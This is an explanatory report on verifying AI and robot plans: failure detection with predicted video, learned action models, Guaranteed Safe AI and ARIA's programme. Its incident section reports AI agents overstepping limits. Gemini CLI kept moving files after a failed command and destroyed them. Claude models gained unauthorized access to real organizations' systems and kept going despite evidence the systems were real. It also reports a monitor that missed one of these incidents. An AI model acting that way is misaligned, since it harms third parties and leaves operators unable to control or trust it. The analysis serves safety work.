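### Comparing the predicted future with the real one

Some robot models predict a short video of what should happen and then choose actions to match it. The video can also serve as a check during execution. Qin, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models*, present a system called FAVOR that works as follows:

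1. The robot model predicts the frames for its next 16 actions, and the system keeps them.
2. After every four actions, a neural network compares the camera view with the matching frame, taking into account the actions so far.
3. If the network's failure score is too high, the robot drops the remaining actions.
4. A second model compares the two images and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle".
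5. The robot follows the instruction, then returns to its original task.

The comparison between predicted and actual frames has to be learned because they can differ in harmless ways, such as a blurred edge. A simple measure of image difference detected 67.6% of failed episodes, while FAVOR's network detected 97.1%. Both used thresholds meant to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. The test set was probably small, since all the reported percentages are consistent with a total of 34 failures.

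Detecting failures turned out to be much easier than recovering from them. The researchers ran 4,000 episodes on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with each version of the system:

| Response to an alarm | Failed episodes out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
| No monitoring | 86 |
| Replan with the original instruction | 83 |
| Corrective instruction, without the predicted frame | 79 |
| FAVOR | 76 |

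FAVOR thus prevented only ten failures, raising the success rate from 97.85% to 98.10%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On a harder version of the benchmark, success rose from 72.60% to 72.98%, and plain replanning didn't help. In Song and Cai's formula, α was about 0.97 on LIBERO but β was only about 0.12, after subtracting any successful episodes that false alarms turned into failures.

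Qin and colleagues explain that the robot model learned from successful demonstrations, so its predictions and actions become unreliable once something has gone wrong. Replanning relies on the model for a new plan in that situation. The 97.1% figure includes alarms raised at any point in an episode, so some may have come too late. The researchers acknowledge that the score may rise only after an error has become irreversible.

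False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If 5% of LIBERO's successful episodes raised an alarm, 4,000 episodes would produce about 196 false alarms and 84 real ones. A robot could respond to each alarm by briefly checking its grip, but if a factory stopped its line each time, the stoppages might do more harm than the failures.

The method also detects a failure only when what happens differs from what the model predicted. If the model predicts a tidy salad on an unwashed board, the camera will show the same thing, so the method will not flag the unwashed board.

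### Two real cases

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. According to Gupta's explanation, given in a report in the database, the Windows move command renames a file when the destination doesn't exist, so each file took the same new name and replaced the one before it, until only the last was left.

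The first command should have created the folder, whose existence was a precondition of every move. Checking once that the folder existed would have prevented the loss. Without that check, the moves appeared to work but had the wrong effect, so the agent had no reason to stop. Slashdot reports that Gupta discovered the problem when he couldn't find the folder on his desktop. By then the agent couldn't restore the files. The case rests on one user's account, but it shows how missing an easily detected failure can lead to silent and irreversible ones.

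In the second case, both people and agents relied on assumptions they had not checked. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) adds that neither the company nor its testing partner knew about the connection, and that checking for internet access beforehand would have helped.

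The models had many chances to notice the mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model later realized its mistake and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

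Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to copies of the model without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to the false instructions, but by September it judged that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

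A false belief doesn't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. When Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly acted as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Warning an agent is therefore not enough if it doesn't act on the warning.

The incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the first three dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on July 24, during a review prompted by a similar incident at OpenAI. That first review missed a fourth incident from January, which was discovered only in August. The two affected organizations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed anything either.

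Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor that raised an alarm within an hour could have limited the damage. Anthropic later tested several monitors on these cases and found that its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. It therefore relied on the belief it was supposed to check, as can also happen in an ensemble whose members share a blind spot.

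### Measuring delay and irreversibility

Whether replanning is enough for a particular deployment depends on two quantities that its operator can measure: how long failures go unnoticed, and what share of actions can't be undone. Let q be that share, and let D be the number of further actions the agent takes before anyone notices a failure. If irreversible actions are spread evenly, the probability that the failed action and the D actions after it can all be undone is

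(1 − q)^(D + 1).

| Share of irreversible actions | Noticed at once | After 10 more actions | After 100 more actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 99% | 89.5% | 36.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 31.4% | almost 0% |

An agent that almost never takes irreversible actions can usually recover from a failure even if it detects it late. If one action in ten is irreversible, even instant detection leaves a 10% chance that the failed action can't be undone.

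These probabilities overstate the risk if most irreversible actions are harmless, but understate it if irreversible actions are more common after a failure. Moving a file is normally easy to reverse, but in Gupta's case the missing folder made each move destructive. Operators should therefore measure q on the actions that follow a failure rather than on a normal day's work.

They also can't measure D from known incidents alone, because the average would leave out failures that nobody has noticed. A better test is to introduce failures with a known correct outcome, as Althoubi did, and count the actions before an alarm. Failures that never raise an alarm should stay in the results as undetected.

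Operators can also reduce q directly. If an agent copies files and confirms the copies before deleting the originals, it only has to retry when a folder is missing. Before an action that can't be made reversible, the agent can confirm the preconditions, for example with the queries that Qu uses, and accept more false alarms than it would elsewhere.

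## Whether the guarantees hold in real environments

SAM's proof rules out failures beforehand only if the sensors are right, the list of facts is complete and the rules stay the same. Any of these conditions can fail in a real warehouse, and the planner will still return plans that are valid in its model.

### Three ways to defeat a safe model

Suppose SAM has learned the loader's real rules. Packages c and d are on the dock, the battery gauge reads full, and the planner returns Load(c), Recharge, Load(d). This plan can fail in three ways:

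| Problem | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong perception | The gauge is stuck at full, but the battery is flat | The first lift fails |
| Missing fact | Package d weighs 50 kg, and the model has no fact for weight | The second lift fails |
| Changed environment | A new truck has a tailgate that closes after each package | The second lift fails |

Each problem needs a different remedy. If the gauge is stuck, a second instrument would help but more logs wouldn't, because the rules are already correct.

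SAM can't discover a missing fact because it learns only from successes. A learner that also recorded failures would have data on two states that look identical, with Load working in one and failing in the other. No consistent model can explain both outcomes, so the conflict would show that a fact was missing, but not which one.

A changed environment is also hard for SAM, which never restores a deleted precondition. Suppose the old truck could be loaded with its tailgate open or closed, so SAM deleted the tailgate precondition. If the new truck can be loaded only with its tailgate open, adding its logs won't restore that precondition. The operator has to realise that the rules have changed, discard the old logs and start again.

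Using an AI system can change its environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles without a driver stepping in. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test result may no longer apply.

*Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov et al., 2026) studies missing facts by simulating scenes that look nearly the same but differ in a hidden property. In one, a robot arm pours a liquid that may be as thin as water or as thick as honey, which changes how long the arm has to hold the glass. In another, a ball hits a tower of blocks made of either wood or steel.

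All three kinds of model tested had trouble with such scenes. Models that interpret images in words named the relevant effects but misjudged whether, for example, a tower would fall. Video models generated smooth videos that broke the laws of physics. A model that planned robot actions chose some physically infeasible ones. More recordings of the same kind may not help, because the hidden property often shows only when the robot acts.

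Thorpe and colleagues propose building a separate model for each question, using only the properties that could change the answer. If a property can't be seen, the system should estimate it, test it or give a conditional answer, such as "the lift works if the package weighs less than 30 kg". They acknowledge that choosing the properties automatically is still the central open problem. In the loader example, a program would have to identify weight as one of those properties.

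### Learning the facts from images

In the loading example, a person supplied the list of facts. A robot with only a camera must infer them from images, so errors in perception can also cause errors in the rules.

Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, studied a robot that rearranges objects. Each log entry contains an image, the number of the action taken and the next image, with no description of what the action does. The system learns an action model in three stages:

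1. A neural network assigns a code to each image, and images with the same code count as the same state. The recorded actions link these states into a graph.
2. A constraint solver creates a set of true-or-false facts, decides which of them hold in each state, and gives every action preconditions and effects that fit the graph.
3. A second network learns to read these facts from new images, so that a planner can work from one picture of the start and one of the goal.

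As with the loader's log, an action without preconditions would fit every recorded success. The solver therefore assumes that an action is impossible in a state if the logs show other actions there but never that one. It allows exceptions, since the robot may not have tried the action. Among models that fit equally well, it prefers those with the fewest effects, then the fewest preconditions. SAM keeps as many preconditions as the logs allow, so STRIPS-WM can produce a permissive model where SAM would not.

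Ajith and Chamzas tested 200 pairs of start and goal images for each plan length. Every plan worked in a block-stacking domain with 16 states and in a table-setting domain with 71 states that used real photographs. In a simulated table-setting domain with 101 states, the success rate fell as plans got longer, even though the model reproduced every recorded transition exactly. They conclude that reproducing the recorded transitions does not guarantee that every plan will work. The perfect scores also cover only the part of each domain that appeared in the recordings.

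When a simulated robot arm carried out the table-setting plans, it sometimes dropped or misplaced objects. If the result was one of the 101 known states, the system could recognise it from a new image and replan. Within those states, the second network was 99.7% accurate even with added errors in the camera's position and the grip. But sometimes an object landed between two of the usual places, which didn't match any known state. The network's readings then became unreliable, and the system couldn't recover.

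In *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces*, Xi, Gould and Thiébaux (2026) used logs that don't record the actions. The learner receives the names of the possible facts and actions, the first and last states, and an image of each state in between. It must work out the facts in each image, the actions and the rules at the same time, and wrong guesses can reinforce each other.

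For example, suppose the loader has a lamp that lights up when the battery is full, but the learner reads the lamp the wrong way round:

| Moment | Lamp | Real charge | Charge according to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | no image | full | full (given) |
| After Load(a) | off | flat | full |
| After Recharge | on | full | flat |
| End | no image | flat | flat (given) |

On this reading, Load neither requires nor uses charge, and Recharge drains the battery. These rules are consistent with every step, but a planner using them would leave Recharge out of its plans. A log that ended after a single lift would reveal the mistake, because its first and last states would show that Load drains the battery.

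Xi and colleagues found that their networks often got stuck on wrong explanations. To correct this, they take a few traces and compute the logically consistent states, actions and rules closest to the networks' guesses. They then train the networks on the corrected versions. This helped in most cases and made it possible to recover the real rules without error. However, a consistency check alone can't catch the mistake with the lamp, because the mistaken explanation is already consistent. The method also assumes that each image fully determines the state, so it can't account for a package's hidden weight.

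### Action models written by language models

A language model can write an action model from a text description, with no logs to check it against. Developers can test the result by running a planner on it, but this finds only some kinds of error.

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a planner to correct PDDL problem files that a language model had written for existing domains. If a file had a syntax error or the planner found no plan, the language model received the error report and made a small correction. The process stopped when the planner found a plan, or after five rounds.

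In one example, the language model leaves out a connection between two locations. The truck can't move, so the planner reports that the problem can't be solved. If the language model had instead invented a connection, the planner could have found a plan, and the process would have stopped.

Most of the improvement came from further training on examples rather than from planner feedback. With Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, the planner could at first solve 9.7% of the files that had valid syntax. The training raised this to 80.1%, and adding the feedback raised it to 80.7%.

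Planner feedback is even less useful for finding missing preconditions. If we remove a precondition from an action model, every plan that worked before still works in the model. A missing precondition therefore can't make a solvable problem unsolvable, so no solvability test can detect it. The loader's model would pass such a test even without the precondition *charged*.

Ye, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *UniDomain*, therefore checked the plans as well. They had language models write an action model for each of 12,393 videos of robots handling objects. Each action model had to pass two tests:

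- A language model wrote five problems, and a planner had to solve at least three of them.
- Another language model read the plan for the hardest solved problem and looked for steps that violated physics or common sense, such as stacking an object on itself.

Without the second test, the planner could solve the problems, but the action models missed essential parts of the task. With both tests, Ye and colleagues report a success rate of 100% on a sample of 40 videos. But they count an action model as successful if it passes the same two tests, and the system revises each model until it passes. If the second language model overlooks a missing precondition, the action model can still pass.

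The videos may help supply preconditions that a language model would miss. In one task, a robot had to put fruit into a bowl that was leaning on a drying rack. A language model planning on its own tried to put the fruit in while the bowl was still on the rack. UniDomain's plan moved the bowl to the table first.

Ye and colleagues then merged 40 of the action models into one with 61 actions. When the system merges two similar actions, it keeps the preconditions and effects of both. Some of the combined effects may be false, as with the airports in the Logistics example.

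The merged model solved 85% of 100 new tasks. Ye and colleagues give three causes for the failures:

| Cause | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Misread image | 53.4 |
| Missing action or fact | 33.3 |
| Misread goal | 13.3 |

Wrong perception and missing vocabulary thus caused nearly nine in ten failures, and wrong preconditions aren't on the list. But they could easily have gone unnoticed. A person controlled the robot remotely and could make up for conditions the model left out, such as how firmly to grip an object. A language model and then human experts judged the plans by reading them, so they could also overlook a missing condition.

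### Guaranteed Safe AI

An AI system whose own model is unproven could still be safe to use if something else checked its actions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a family of such approaches, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including any uncertainty.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
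- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box. Like SAM's guarantee, this one holds only relative to the world model, but it covers whether the system's actions are acceptable, not whether its plans work.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but fewer than 0.4% failed per decade after engineers developed better theory.

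The world model's predictions can be imprecise, as long as they include every outcome that might occur and the verifier shows that all the included outcomes are acceptable. They can even include outcomes that can't occur. Dalrymple and colleagues call this conservative over-approximation. It is especially useful for human behaviour, which is probably too complex for a model to predict accurately while remaining understandable.

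Suppose the specification is that a moving loader must never hit a worker. The model doesn't need to predict where workers will go if we can assume that no worker moves faster than 2 metres per second. The loader travels at 1 metre per second and takes one second to stop. In that second, the distance between them can shrink by at most 3 metres, so the loader is safe if it brakes whenever a worker comes within 3 metres.

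This proof covers every path a worker could take, but it fails if someone cycles across the dock at 5 metres per second or if a shelf hides a worker from the sensor. Raising the model's speed limit for people to 5 metres per second would cover the cyclist, but the loader would then have to stop whenever anyone came within 6 metres, and it might hardly move on a busy dock.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks low. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no world model, because the specification is proved to hold in every possible world. A system can combine levels, for example by using a stricter model for its sensors than for people.

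### Can the world be modelled well enough?

One objection is that the world is too complex, and sometimes too chaotic, to model accurately enough for a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. They give three replies to the objection.

First, a guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n, which is about 37% for 1,000 steps when ε is 0.1%. As with trust regions, ε is hard to estimate where data are scarce.

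Second, they argue that an AI system could seriously threaten humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an agent can succeed with a poor model by correcting its mistakes along the way, as CMAX does. The agent needs only one route that works, while a safety guarantee has to cover every way of causing harm.

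Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model makes them explicit, which is useful because people can then question and monitor them. But an explicit model doesn't show what it leaves out. The loader's model lists charge as a precondition, and someone reading it couldn't tell that weight matters too. Thorpe and colleagues warn that models trained only to predict observations could certify unsafe behaviour for this reason.

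### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple originally led the programme. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

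The programme has since changed direction and cancelled the competition for £18 million it had set aside for a team to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann later replaced Dalrymple as director. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The agency had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI, assuming that high-risk models might not become openly available, but this proved wrong. First-round projects are continuing. The team for one project, on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 specialists and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

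Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis from May 2026, that the £18 million now funds tools that help AI agents build mathematical models and proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier US programme showed that this approach can work, when software components with mathematical proofs withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

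Software is a favourable case for proofs because people have already written down most of the rules that govern it. But attackers may do something the proof doesn't cover. ARIA therefore asks applicants to state their assumptions about attackers clearly, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

ARIA says it changed direction because AI is progressing quickly and better cybersecurity is urgently needed, so the change doesn't show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. But the programme will begin where assumptions are easier to state than in a warehouse or a hospital.

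Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The programme also plans to monitor systems while they run and flag observations that don't fit the world model. Such a monitor could detect the truck's tailgate closing unexpectedly if it has a sensor for the tailgate.

### Validating a model for its intended use

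A proof can't show that its own assumptions are true, so somebody has to test them. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, published in July 2026, argues that this is the responsibility of whoever deploys a system trained, tested or guided by a learned environment. Validation should come before use because an error in the environment can spread unnoticed to every system trained in it and every certificate based on it.

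Stanford Law School presents a set of principles for designers, buyers and auditors in which the need for validation depends on how a world model is used rather than on its type. A model needs validation if its output moves physical equipment, informs a safety decision or supports a certificate that others rely on. A loading model would need validation in a warehouse but not in a video game. The school considers strict rules premature because the science of evaluating world models is incomplete.

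One possible test comes from *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which argues that a model should correctly predict the difference between the results of two actions, measured in real data held out of training. An operator could test preconditions in a similar way, by trying to lift the same package with a full battery and then with a flat one. A model that lacks the precondition that the battery is charged would predict success both times and fail the test.

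Tests in a simulator are weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that the value of these tests depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system and whether the simulated conditions cover the real ones. A simulator trained on the same logs as the loader's model may have the same gaps.

For the loader, validation could include the following checks:

| Question | Possible check |
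|---|---|
| Are the sensors right? | Compare the gauge with a separate voltmeter |
| Is a fact missing? | Repeat lifts in states that the model treats as identical, but with different weights and floor surfaces |
| Do the planner's own plans work? | Carry out plans chosen by the planner, not only those in the logs |
| What happens beyond the model's limits? | Present a package that is too heavy and see whether the loader stops safely |
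| Have the rules changed? | Repeat the tests after replacing the truck, the battery or the software |

The number of trials needed depends on the failure rate the operator can accept. If the real rate were 1%, the chance of 299 successes in a row would be about 5%. After 299 trials without a failure, the operator can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995 trials without a failure. These figures apply only if the trials are a random sample of the jobs the loader will actually do.

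Stanford Law School also calls for a time-stamped record of the model version, what the system perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. This record would help the operator find out why a lift failed. If the gauge read full but a voltmeter shows the battery was flat, the problem was perception. If every listed precondition really held, either the model is missing a fact or the rules have changed, and earlier records of the same lift can help show which. Somebody also needs the authority to stop the loader until the operator has found the cause.
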